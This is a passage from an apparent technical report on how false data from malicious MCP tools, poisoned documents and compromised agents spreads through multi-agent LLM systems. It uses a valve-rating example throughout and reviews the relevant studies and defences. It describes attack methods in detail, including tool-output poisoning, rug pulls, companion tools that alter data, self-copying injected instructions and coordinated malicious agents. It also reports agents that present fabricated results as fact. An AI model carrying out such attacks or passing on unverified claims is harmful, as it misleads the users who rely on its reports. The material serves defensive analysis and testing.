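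Each of these conditions helps the false result pass an ordinary check. The result passes a format check because it is a number, and it passes a check for failed calls because the call succeeded. Someone skimming the log sees an answer about the right valve, with a plausible rating for a high-pressure valve. To find the error, someone has to compare the number with another source.

Zhao and colleagues list false information as a separate attack, which is unusual in research on MCP. They sort attacks into 12 categories by which part of a server the attacker alters. One category covers the output of tools. Their example is an investment tool that gives accurate analyses for a time and then urges the user to buy a particular stock. Another category covers the output of resources, the MCP term for files and other data that a server offers. A malicious server could, for instance, add stock recommendations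 that the research firm Morningstar never made.

The researchers built one malicious server for each category and ran most of the attacks 15 times on each combination of host application and model. The tool-output attack succeeded every time on all ten combinations. According to the paper, the hosts didn't filter the results, and the models passed the malicious content on to users. This doesn't necessarily mean that false numbers always get through, because the category also includes phishing links and hidden instructions, and the paper doesn't specify which of these the test server returned.

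The success rate of the resource-output attack depended heavily on the host. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack succeeded every time in Claude Desktop, which passes the data to the model as a text file, but only 13.3% of the time in fast-agent, which inserts the data into the user's message. An operator therefore can't infer a system's vulnerability from the model alone.

Security scanners missed most of the malicious output. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each category, and tested two scanners on them. The first, mcp-scan, caught four servers, all because of their tool descriptions. The second, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to inspect the code and configuration, and caught two of the ten servers with malicious tool output. A scanner that reads code would be even less useful against the rating company, which runs its code on its own computers. OX found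 that 67% of MCP servers run on infrastructure that the publisher controls, so outsiders can't verify their code.

### How readily agents accept wrong results

Researchers have also studied how agents respond to wrong results, whatever the cause. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often gave up correct answers they had reached without the tool. In some cases, an agent adopted the wrong result even after questioning it or stating the right answer in its written reasoning, which suggests that noticing a problem doesn't always prevent the error.

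*ToolGate* (2026) reports a lower rate for agents that answer questions about images. When an agent's own answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. These agents could see the image, but the data agent cannot observe the valve independently.

Even accidental tool faults can mislead agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into tools that handle files, databases and web requests. They ran four agents a total of 2,100 times, and between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer presented as fact. Typically, the agent had accepted the faulty data without retrying the call or mentioning a problem. An attacker can choose a more plausible value than a random fault would produce, so deliberate errors may be harder to notice.

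Persistently wrong results can be worse than no results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that received misleading information from their tools could do worse than agents that received no information about the task. Telling agents to be sceptical helped only modestly. Agents that checked a result and rejected it often fell back on their own answer, which was not necessarily reliable. The data agent probably has no answer of its own, so if it rejects the tool's figure and has no other source, it can only report that it doesn't know.

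Agents may also overestimate what a tool has checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task with evidence that was physically impossible given where things were supposed to be. None of 11 models challenged it. Some called a verification tool that checked only whether the times were consistent, and then reported full confidence. The valve system could make a similar mistake with a "verified supplier" label. The rating company might award the label after confirming only that supplier B is a registered business, and the writing agent might then treat the label as support for the 400-bar figure.

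*TradeTrap* (2025) includes the experiment most like the valve example. It tested AI agents that trade stocks by giving them false prices and news through a fake MCP server, while the tool for placing trades still worked. The agents' strategies became incoherent, and their decisions no longer matched the trades they had made. This attack is more severe than a false rating because the fake server controlled both the prices and the news, while the rating company controls only one of the valve system's sources.

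### Approved tools that change later

An administrator who tests the rating tool before approving it learns only how it behaves that day. A provider can return correct figures until customers trust the tool and then start returning false ones. Security researchers call this a rug pull. If the tool runs on the provider's computers, the provider can change its answers without sending the manufacturer anything to install.

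A tool that runs on the provider's computers can also change. Zhao and colleagues note that a provider's configuration text may set the host to fetch the latest version whenever it starts. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that some tools load their descriptions from the provider's server when the agent starts. An administrator who reads the installed code may therefore see a harmless description, while the model later receives a different one.

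Pinning a tool to one version doesn't necessarily stop its dependencies from changing. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server at the security company Corelight that was pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would also fetch packages again from a public registry, either at every launch or at every rebuild. An attacker who hijacked one of those packages could alter the tool's answers without changing its provider or version number.

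Tools that become malicious later may be less common than tools that are malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of servers, presumably of those OX judged malicious, were already malicious in the first version OX observed. But this figure could miss a provider that changes its answers without publishing a new version, which is all the rating company would need to do.

### Tools that alter other tools' data

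An attacker can falsify a rating without controlling the rating tool. Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools presented as helpers for another tool's input or output. When an agent uses one of these tools, the tool can copy or change the data that passes through it.

One of their demonstrations targets a YouTube search tool that expects search words followed by a number. The researchers wrote a helper tool, described as putting requests into this format, which the agent calls before searching. The helper formats requests as described, but if a request is about a particular election candidate, its server replaces the search words with a phrase about a scandal involving that candidate. The YouTube tool works correctly but runs the altered search, so the user receives misleading results.

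In another demonstration, the malicious tool runs after the genuine one. It is presented as a format checker for financial data that the agent has just fetched, but it raises the stock price in that data by 10%.

A compromised free unit converter could mislead a valve buyer even when the rating tool is accurate. Suppose the rating tool correctly reports a certified pressure of 3,626 psi, which equals 250 bar. The data agent passes the figure to the converter, which returns 400 bar. If anyone later questions the rating company, its records will show that it gave the right answer.

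Li, Cui and colleagues built a program called Chord to find out how many tools are vulnerable. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. For each target tool, Chord writes malicious companion tools and tries them on five tasks, both before and after the target. Agents called the companion in tests of 50 targets. Chord obtained data in tests of 48 targets and altered data in tests of 45, or 68% of the 66 tools. In one run, it replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's, so the agent would have looked up a genuine price for the wrong company.

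These figures measure how many tools are vulnerable rather than how often the attack works. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once in five attempts. For half of the tools whose data Chord could alter, the attack succeeded in at least two of the five attempts.

The agents sometimes called a tool they didn't need. GPT-4o mini could already supply the stock symbols of public companies and use a financial news tool correctly. When it was also given a tool for looking up the symbols, it relied on that tool instead. An operator who adds a convenient tool may therefore create a new entry point for false information without giving the agent any new ability.

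### Harmful actions and false information

Most of the MCP studies measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking a key or changing a file, so their success rates don't show how often an agent would accept a false pressure rating. The table compares what the studies counted.

| Study | What counted as success | Result | Does it measure false information? |
|---|---|---|---|
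| MCPTox | The agent used a genuine tool to follow a poisoned description | 36.5% on average | No, though some cases changed a value in a call |
| MCP Security Bench | The attack achieved its aim, such as changing a file | 40.35% on average | No |
| *MCP-ITP* | The agent called a powerful tool that the task didn't require | 7.4% to 84.2%, depending on the model | No |
| *When MCP Servers Attack* | The malicious server had its intended effect | 100% for tool output | Unclear, because the category includes other kinds of output |
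| *Les Dissonances* | A malicious tool obtained or altered another tool's data | 48 of 66 tools for obtaining data, 45 for altering it | Yes, for altered data, but not for the user's final decision |
| *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* | The agent adopted a wrong result | Over a third for each tool, 68.0% for web search | Yes |

Two other sets of tests follow the same division between harmful actions and false information. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) measures harmful actions, since it used 32 poisoned tools and confirmed successful attacks from changed files and logs. The tests in *MCPShield* (2026) include a weather tool that returns manipulated results and a checking tool that reports malicious files as safe.

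For the valve system, the studies of tools that return wrong results are more relevant than the higher-profile work on poisoned tool descriptions. But they don't provide a probability that can be used unchanged in a threat model, because agents may treat a specialist rating service differently from a web search.

### Real incidents

Reported attacks involving tools and add-ons have mostly been attempts to steal data. In one 2026 campaign, attackers published copies of existing skills, which are instructions for how an agent should do a task, in a public registry called skills.sh. The copies were harmless until they had gained users, when the attackers added instructions to steal passwords, access keys and other credentials. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though not all by different users (TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims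 than ever*). TechRadar mentions stolen credentials but no false data.

In June 2026, a self-spreading program infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. According to Help Net Security, it sought the access keys of AI coding assistants, so it too was an attempt at theft.

OX's study covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. These figures again suggest theft, and Infosecurity Magazine gives no separate count of tools that falsified their answers.

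A flaw in Context7, a service that supplies software documentation to coding assistants, is closer to the valve example. People who registered a software library there could add special instructions for AI assistants, and the service passed them on unfiltered. In a test, researchers at Noma Labs used this feature to make an assistant steal and delete files. The company behind Context7 fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there is no evidence that attackers had exploited it (Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*). An attacker could presumably have used the same feature to deliver false documentation, even though the provider was honest.

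None of these incidents involved deliberately feeding users false data through a tool, and confirmed cases of this from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Such cases may actually be rarer, because an attacker can use or sell a stolen key at once but profits from a false valve rating only if the right buyer relies on it. They are also harder to detect, because a false rating may look like a clerical error even after the valve fails.

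### Three ways the rating tool could return 400 bar

The data agent receives the same false reply whether the rating company is dishonest, an intruder has altered its system, or it has unknowingly copied bad data. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the company's answers over time, between customers, or with the original source.

| Cause | How 400 gets into the reply | What a comparison might reveal |
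|---|---|---|
| Dishonest company | The company knows the figure is 250 but returns 400. It may also state in the tool's description that it checks every certificate. | Other customers may receive 250, if the company lies only to some of them. |
| Intruder in an honest company's systems | The intruder changes the stored figure, the tool's code or one of its supporting packages. | The tool may return 250 before the break-in and again after the company repairs the damage. |
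| Bad data that an honest company passes on | The company's software copies 400 from supplier B's website. | Every customer receives 400 every time, and the figure matches supplier B's website but not the certificate. |

Calling the tool again may expose an intruder's temporary change, but it won't help if the company copied the figure from supplier B. Comparing the rating with supplier B's website won't help either, because the two will agree. The writing agent may then count the rating as a fourth source for 400 bar, even though it only repeats supplier B's own claim.

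## How a false claim travels through a team of agents

The rating tool's false figure of 400 bar reaches the buyer only if the data agent passes it on and the writing agent puts it in the report. Before then, another agent may contradict the figure, repeat it or leave it out. Developers often hope that a team will catch errors a single agent would miss. The experiments so far suggest that whether it does depends mostly on how many of the agents have read the false claim.

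### The team as a graph

Researchers usually describe a team of agents as a graph, with agents as nodes and the message channels between them as edges. In the valve system, the planning agent has an edge to each of the three searching agents, and each of those has an edge to the writing agent. A false rating enters at the data agent, one edge from the writing agent. A false note in memory is worse if the planning agent reads it, because that agent writes the other agents' instructions.

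The graph also determines which agents can dispute a claim. The documents agent has the 250-bar certificate, but no edge connects it to the data agent, so it never receives the tool's figure of 400. Only the writing agent receives both figures. The developer could let the searching agents read each other's messages over several rounds. The documents agent could then dispute the 400, but it could also accept it.

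Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, write one round of such an exchange as

*rᵢ*(*t*) = LLM( *q*, *Mᵢ*(*t* − 1), *Oᵢ*(*t* − 1) )

Here *rᵢ*(*t*) is the message that agent *i* writes in round *t*, *q* is the question, *Mᵢ* is the agent's memory of earlier rounds, and *Oᵢ* is the set of messages its neighbours sent in the previous round. A claim moves one edge per round, so it takes four rounds to cross a chain of five agents. If every agent receives messages from every other, the claim reaches all of them in one round.

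The formula doesn't record where a neighbour got its information. If the data agent writes "certified pressure: 400 bar" without mentioning the tool, the writing agent can't tell whether the figure came from a certificate, a rating company or supplier B's website.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Injected instructions can spread from agent to agent, just as false claims can. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages for the agent to abandon its task, do the attacker's task instead and copy the instructions into its output, where the next agent would read them. The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the message history, because the attack stopped spreading if a single agent failed to copy the instructions.

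Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The planted text spread from one infected agent to the whole town, but only when it also manipulated the score agents used to decide which memories were important. Otherwise, the infection soon died out. GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it carried out the orders more accurately once it was infected.

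The data agent passes on a false pressure rating because its job is to pass on ratings, so the rating can spread without containing an instruction to copy itself.

### MisinfoTask

Li and colleagues built MisinfoTask, a set of 108 tasks, to measure what happens when the planted text is a false argument. The tasks cover conceptual reasoning, fact-checking, applying a procedure, interpreting formal language and logical analysis. Each comes with a reference solution, four to eight plausible but wrong arguments, and the correct facts.

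A team of three to six agents worked on each task for five rounds, and then a concluding agent wrote the answer. The researchers ran the teams on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They planted the false arguments in one agent's system prompt, the shared database or the output of one agent's simulated tool.

GPT-4o then judged the final answers on two measures. Misinformation toxicity rates, from 0 to 10, how far the answer adopts the false claim. Task success is the share of tasks the team completed properly. Under attack, average toxicity rose from 1.28 to about 4.71, and task success fell from 87.47% to 67.70%.

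About 12.5% of tasks failed without an attack, so the attack accounts for about 20 points of the 32% failure rate under attack. The judge also gave clean answers an average toxicity score of 1.28, so a low score may not indicate any misinformation.

Toxicity more than tripled, while task success fell by less than a quarter. One possible reason for the difference is that an answer can do most of what the user asked and still contain the false claim. A valve report might correctly compare five suppliers on price, delivery and maintenance but give one wrong pressure. A judge might well mark that report as a success, even though the error could burst a pipe. An operator who measures only task success could miss it.

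The available breakdown suggests that a larger model did not help much. The first two rows of the table show averages across the three attacks. The DeepSeek rows come from a separate experiment in the same work.

| Model and attack | Toxicity | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, average of three attacks | 5.22 | 67.43% |
| GPT-4o, average of three attacks | 4.90 | 67.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one agent's system prompt | 4.88 | 69.44% |
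| DeepSeek-V3, shared database | 4.93 | 63.89% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one agent's tool | 4.24 | 70.37% |

In Li and colleagues' results, poisoning the shared database did the most damage to DeepSeek-V3. That would make sense, because every agent can fetch from the database, while the other two attacks start with a single agent. But DeepSeek-V3 succeeded at 69 of 108 tasks under the database attack and 75 under the system prompt attack, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool attack produced the lowest toxicity, but results from one model aren't enough to show that tools are the safest entry point.

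When a team had no defence and a persistent source of false arguments, its agents' average toxicity also kept rising from round to round, so further discussion did not correct the error.

The fall in task success can only be estimated at roughly 17 to 20 points, because the paper's text and tables disagree. Li and colleagues left the headline figures in the abstract unchanged when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The text gives task success under attack as 67.70%, but the attack rows in the main table average 70.80%. The introduction gives the fall as 20.04 points, but the results imply 19.77. Some percentages in the table are also impossible with 108 tasks, even over three runs. For example, 83.75% of 324 task runs is 271.35, which is not a whole number.

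### How close MisinfoTask comes to a real attack

Each of the three attacks gives the attacker an advantage that a real attacker would have to work for. The "prompt injection" edits an agent's system prompt, which requires insider access. Supplier B's text would arrive in a document, which has less authority than a system prompt, so the result probably overstates the danger from outsiders.

The poisoned texts go straight into the shared database. The PoisonedRAG experiments suggest that a planted text is easily retrieved once it is there, but supplier B would first need permission to upload it.

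The tool attack is the closest to what a dishonest provider could do, since a provider controls its tool's output. However, the simulated tool returned an argument, while the rating tool returns a number in a field. It isn't obvious which is more persuasive. An argument gives the model reasons to believe the claim, but the model can also find fault with those reasons.

Two other features of the test make the attacks look weaker than they might be in practice. The concluding agent's prompt warns that it may meet misinformation, and many deployed systems have no such warning. More importantly, Li and colleagues used only claims that contradict what the models learned in training, so any agent in the team could in principle recognise them as false. Training would not help an agent recognise a false claim about supplier B's certified pressure.

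These distortions have opposite effects, and nobody has measured how large they are. MisinfoTask is good evidence that false arguments can get from one agent into a team's final answer, but it can't show how likely supplier B's false figure is to reach the buyer.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

A team might still be safer than a single agent if its members correct each other. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using honest agents, some of which had read a false passage. The valve buyer's situation is similar, because the web agent that reports 400 bar is doing its job properly with a bad source.

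The researchers used three existing sets of questions on common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. For each question, a model wrote a passage that pointed to a wrong answer. In the first tests, on single agents, a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually changed it by no more than 6 points. A plain false statement lowered accuracy about as much as the same falsehood written as propaganda or a conspiracy theory.

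In the team experiments, three agents running on the same model debated each question for up to five turns, and one, two or all three of them had read the false passage. The debate ended either in a vote or in "consensus", which meant taking the last speaker's answer.

Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three independent runs of the same model, giving the false passage to as many runs as there were debaters who received it. If debate helps agents correct each other, it should beat this vote.

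With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others during debate, whereas in a silent vote they outnumbered it.

### Why the team looks robust

A debate in which one of three agents is misinformed still looks much safer than a single agent that has read the false passage. Becker and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the other two agents never saw the passage and their answers outweigh the misinformed agent's.

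A small calculation shows how far dilution alone can go. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an agent that has read nothing false is right 90% of the time, and an agent that has read the false passage is right 30% of the time. Call these chances *p* and *q*, and suppose the three answers are independent. With one misinformed agent, the majority is right if both of the others are right, or if one of them is right and the misinformed agent is too:

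*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* = 0.81 + 0.054 = 0.864

The same reasoning gives the other cases.

| Agents that read the false passage | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One | 86% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three | 22% |

So a team with one misinformed member scores 86%, against 30% for a misinformed agent alone, even though no agent corrected another. Someone who compared only those two figures would credit the discussion with a gain that came from the number of agents. The probabilities in this example are invented but not extreme, since the passages in the debate experiments lowered single agents' accuracy on the moral questions by 57 to 81 points.

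The bottom row shows the opposite effect. When all three agents have read the false passage, the vote is less reliable than any single agent, because a majority is more likely than an individual to give the more common answer, which here is the false one.

Discussion did help when two or three agents were misinformed. Debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote and by up to 29 when it ended by consensus. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B gained on all three kinds of question, while Llama 3.3 gained only in some cases and did worse than the silent vote on the common-sense questions. Even so, when all the agents were misinformed, none had the missing information, and their debate ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing false.

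### How the misinformed agent wins

The misinformed agents had more chances to change a colleague's answer because they disagreed much more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% for the others. When an agent disagreed with a misinformed colleague, it was no more likely to switch to that colleague's answer than when it disagreed with any other colleague.

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the outcome, so a misinformed agent in that position can override the other two agents even when they are right. This largely explains why voting did better than consensus in several of the tests with one misinformed agent. When all three were misinformed, consensus did as well or better, probably because the last speaker could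 weigh the arguments instead of counting answers.

The writing agent always speaks last in the valve system. It may still notice the certificate if the data agent passes it a false figure, but when a false note in memory reaches the writing agent itself, there is no later agent to overrule it.

Becker and colleagues also describe a case from digital forensics in which agreement between agents would be worthless. Another researcher, Trivedi, showed language models an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps that relied on an unsupported claim about Windows 10's default behavior. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they knew enough to object. A writing agent could likewise approve a sensible-looking recommendation without checking where the 400 came from.

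### Why dilution may not protect the valve buyer

In these experiments, the agents that had not read the false passage could still answer from their own knowledge, and their answers outweighed the misinformed agent's. But an agent that has read nothing about supplier B's valve has no answer to contribute. If one agent has read 400 bar and two have found nothing, 400 bar wins by one vote to none. Adding more agents would not change this, but adding another genuine document would.

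Two agents now report 400 bar and only the documents agent reports 250, so a majority vote would give the valve buyer the wrong figure. The table above assumes independent errors, but if the rating company copied supplier B's site, the two agents are wrong for the same reason. The writing agent would do better to check where each figure came from than to count how many agents report it.

### A one-sentence warning

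Becker and colleagues tested two simple precautions. One was a sentence in the prompt warning agents that the additional information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped only in some cases, by 6 to 10 points, because the other two agents usually determined the decision already.

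The warning did no statistically clear harm when the passage was true or when there was no passage, so it is easy to recommend, with a reservation for systems like the valve buyer's. A sceptical agent in these tests could rely on prior knowledge, but the data agent has none to rely on. If it treats every source as doubtful, it will treat the genuine certificate as doubtful too.

The other precaution was an extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the models. The researchers think the list came too late, because the debaters had already stated their answers. A checking agent in the valve system would therefore probably be more useful before the writing agent drafts its recommendation.

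The results cover three open-weight models and machine-written passages. The debates used only passages that two judging models had confirmed as misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, the excluded passages did a third to a seventh as much harm to single agents. The measured losses therefore reflect effective misinformation rather than the average false web page.

### Agents that coordinate an attack

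An attacker who controls more than one agent can use more effective tactics than repeating a claim. Luo and colleagues tested teams of five agents in which two malicious agents tried to get the team to choose a particular wrong answer. All five agents discussed each question for three rounds and then voted.

In the independent version of the attack, the two malicious agents argued separately. In the cooperative version, each one saw what its ally had said in the previous round, and a language model judged whether the ally's argument was strong or weak. If it was strong, the agent endorsed it, so that agreement seemed to be growing. Otherwise, the agent made a new argument for the same wrong answer.

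The experiment used 400 questions from each of three collections, covering general knowledge, common sense and logic. Across all models and collections, the team succeeded 35.67% of the time under the independent attack, and the attackers got their chosen answer 61.42% of the time. Under the cooperative attack, those rates were 30.33% and 67.19%. Team success was 5.34 percentage points lower under the cooperative attack, a relative drop of about 15%. The 5.34-point difference is mislabeled as the relative drop in the paper's abstract.

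Most of that difference comes from one model. The table averages the three collections.

| Model | Team success, independent attack | Team success, cooperative attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% | 1.2 points |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did so badly under the independent attack that coordination had little room to make its results worse. For Qwen-Plus, the choice of model mattered far more than whether the attackers cooperated. Operators should probably worry much less about coordination than about whether an attacker can control two agents at all.

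The main results also don't include teams without malicious agents, so they don't show how much of the failure the attack caused. Some of these questions are hard, and a weak model would get many of them wrong anyway. The vote also favours the attackers, who start with two of the five votes. They get a majority if they persuade one honest agent, or if one makes the same mistake unprompted.

With Qwen-Plus, the undefended team's success rate fell after each round of discussion. In the debates between honest agents, however, Becker and colleagues found that groups tended to converge rather than drift towards the wrong answer. The results may differ because malicious agents keep pressing the false claim and change their arguments, while an honest agent that has read one false passage can be persuaded to drop it. Still, in debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that began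 with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

Supplier B would need successful injections against two agents to copy this attack. It could more easily publish the same false figure where two honest agents would find it, and they would then support each other without being told to. This is closer to the debates in which two of the three agents were misinformed than to a conspiracy, and a threat model should treat it as the more likely case.

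### Testing one's own system

Published studies differ too much in their models, claims and measures for an operator to adopt any one study's rate. Testing the operator's own system is more informative, and the weaknesses of these studies suggest how to design the test.

The test needs claims that the model cannot check from memory. For the valve system, the operator could take 30 facts from its own certificates and write a plausible false version of each. It should first ask the model about each fact without any documents, and put the facts that the model answers correctly in a separate group. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the system's resistance comes from what the model learned in training, which won't help with a certificate issued next month.

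In a test, false documents should enter the system where a real attacker could put them. The tester can work in a copy of the system, upload a data sheet through the supplier portal with a supplier's account, and let the normal software index it. Suppose the documents agent retrieves the false sheet half the time and passes the figure on in 90% of those cases, and the writing agent then reports it 60% of the time. The figure then reaches the buyer in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 27%, of cases. A test that pasted the figure straight into the writing agent's context would skip the earlier steps and give a rate of 60%.

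Recording each step separately also lets the operator see where to intervene. In that example, a better checking rule for uploads could lower the 50%, and requiring the certificate to be named with every pressure could lower the 60%. The log should show whether each message kept the source's name, because a figure that has lost its source is much harder for the buyer to question.

A fair comparison requires several versions of the same run.

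| What the system receives | What the result is for |
|---|---|
| Genuine documents only | How often it gets the pressure wrong without an attack |
| An extra data sheet with the correct pressure | Whether an additional document changes the answer by itself |
| An extra data sheet with the false pressure | The effect of the false claim |
| The same false sheet and genuine documents, given to one agent | Whether dividing the work among several agents helps |

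The last row adapts the silent vote to a team whose members have different jobs. It uses a single agent that reads everything the team's web, documents and data agents read. This is close to a fair comparison, which three copies of the writing agent would not be. The prompts should also differ as little as possible, because on Becker and colleagues' factual questions, switching Llama 3.3 to the prompt used for debates cut a single agent's accuracy from 64% to 53%, before any misinformation or discussion.

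Each question needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same input. If an attack succeeds in a share *s* of *n* independent runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 20 runs and a 50% success rate, the margin is 22 percentage points either way. If the attack never succeeds in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes around 300 runs without a success. Ten runs on each of 30 facts give more information about the system than 300 runs on one fact, although repeated runs on the same fact are not fully independent.

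The operator should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. A program can search each report for the false pressure, but a person needs to read a sample, because a report may mention 400 bar only to reject it. Reports that give the false figure with a specific warning should be counted separately, and so should reports that give no figure. Becker and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong and found that, for GLM-4.7-Flash, this explained much of the apparent advantage of consensus over voting in five-agent debates.

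Finally, the tester should remove the false data sheet and ask about the same valve again in a new session. If the report still lists 400 bar, the figure has reached memory or another stored document.

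## Defences against false content, and what each leaves open

Suppose a test of the valve system shows that the false figure of 400 bar reaches the buyer in 27% of cases, and the operator has to choose defences. Researchers designed many of the best-known defences to stop planted text from acting as an instruction. Even a defence that does this perfectly can let the false figure through, because a data sheet can be wrong without containing any instructions.

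### Keeping data from acting as instructions

Some defences try to detect injected instructions or train models to resist them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of twelve such defences. Most had originally let almost no attacks through, but attackers who knew how each defence worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

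Other designs don't rely on the model to tell orders from facts. Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed using two models. A privileged model decides which tools to call but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. Going by the description from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL would handle the valve purchase like this:

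1. **Planning.** The privileged model reads the buyer's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The program might search the knowledge base for supplier B's data sheet, extract the certified pressure and put it in the report.
2. **Reading.** When the program runs, the quarantined model reads the data sheet and returns the pressure. The privileged model never sees the data sheet.
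3. **Tracking.** The software that runs the program records where each value came from.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the software checks these records against fixed rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

A hidden instruction to email the company's price list to supplier B would fail, because the program has no step that sends email. But the false pressure value would reach the report. The quarantined model would read 400, and the software would correctly record that it came from the data sheet.

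The quarantined model reads the whole data sheet, so a hidden instruction that only asks for a false number, such as 400, could still succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that an attacker can influence this model's output without changing the plan.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary, from what they claim to prevent. The designers also demonstrate two side channels, through which information can leak indirectly despite the controls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design trusts the user's first message and doesn't inspect the agent's final output. That trust would be misplaced if the buyer had clicked a "summarise" button on supplier B's website, because supplier B would have written the message.

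Agents with these controls complete fewer tasks and use more computation. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. They tested another system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The test used one small model, and the researchers work for a company that is building similar controls.

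### Why secure instructions don't guarantee a correct answer

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that a secure agent would need. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction. Data flow integrity means that values reach only the places they are allowed to go. Tool integrity means that tools do only what they are declared to do. Judgment integrity means that irrelevant material doesn't sway the agent's decisions.

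In one assessment of 11 defences, CaMeL fully provides instruction and data flow integrity but no judgment or tool integrity, and none of the 11 fully provides either of those last two. Judgment is hard to protect because a system can't isolate an agent from the evidence it needs. For example, an agent that compares products has to read what sellers have written about them.

They define judgment integrity as

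*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the outside data, *J* is the agent's decision and δ is irrelevant material that an attacker adds. The example given for δ is a paper's praise of itself as the best work in its field, which should make no difference to an agent reviewing it. But a false pressure rating is relevant, and even a perfect reasoner who had only the false data sheet would answer 400. So, on a natural reading of the definition, an agent could have judgment integrity and still give the buyer the wrong figure. To avoid this, it would need better evidence as well as better reasoning.

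### Newer versions of the same idea

Later designs extend CaMeL's protection to more tasks and more agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. FIDES can hide untrusted data from the planning model and use a quarantined model to extract answers from it in a fixed format. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

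A fixed answer format limits what an attacker can send but doesn't ensure that it's true. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the same restriction to web agents, and none of the attacks in its test took control of the agent. Its threat model allows the attacker to return any value of the right type, so if the agent asks for a pressure in bar, the format accepts both 250 and 400.

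Teams of agents need extra protection because one agent's untrusted data can become another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the database text in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

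The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the record of where the data came from. It was tested with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent separately | 0.2% |
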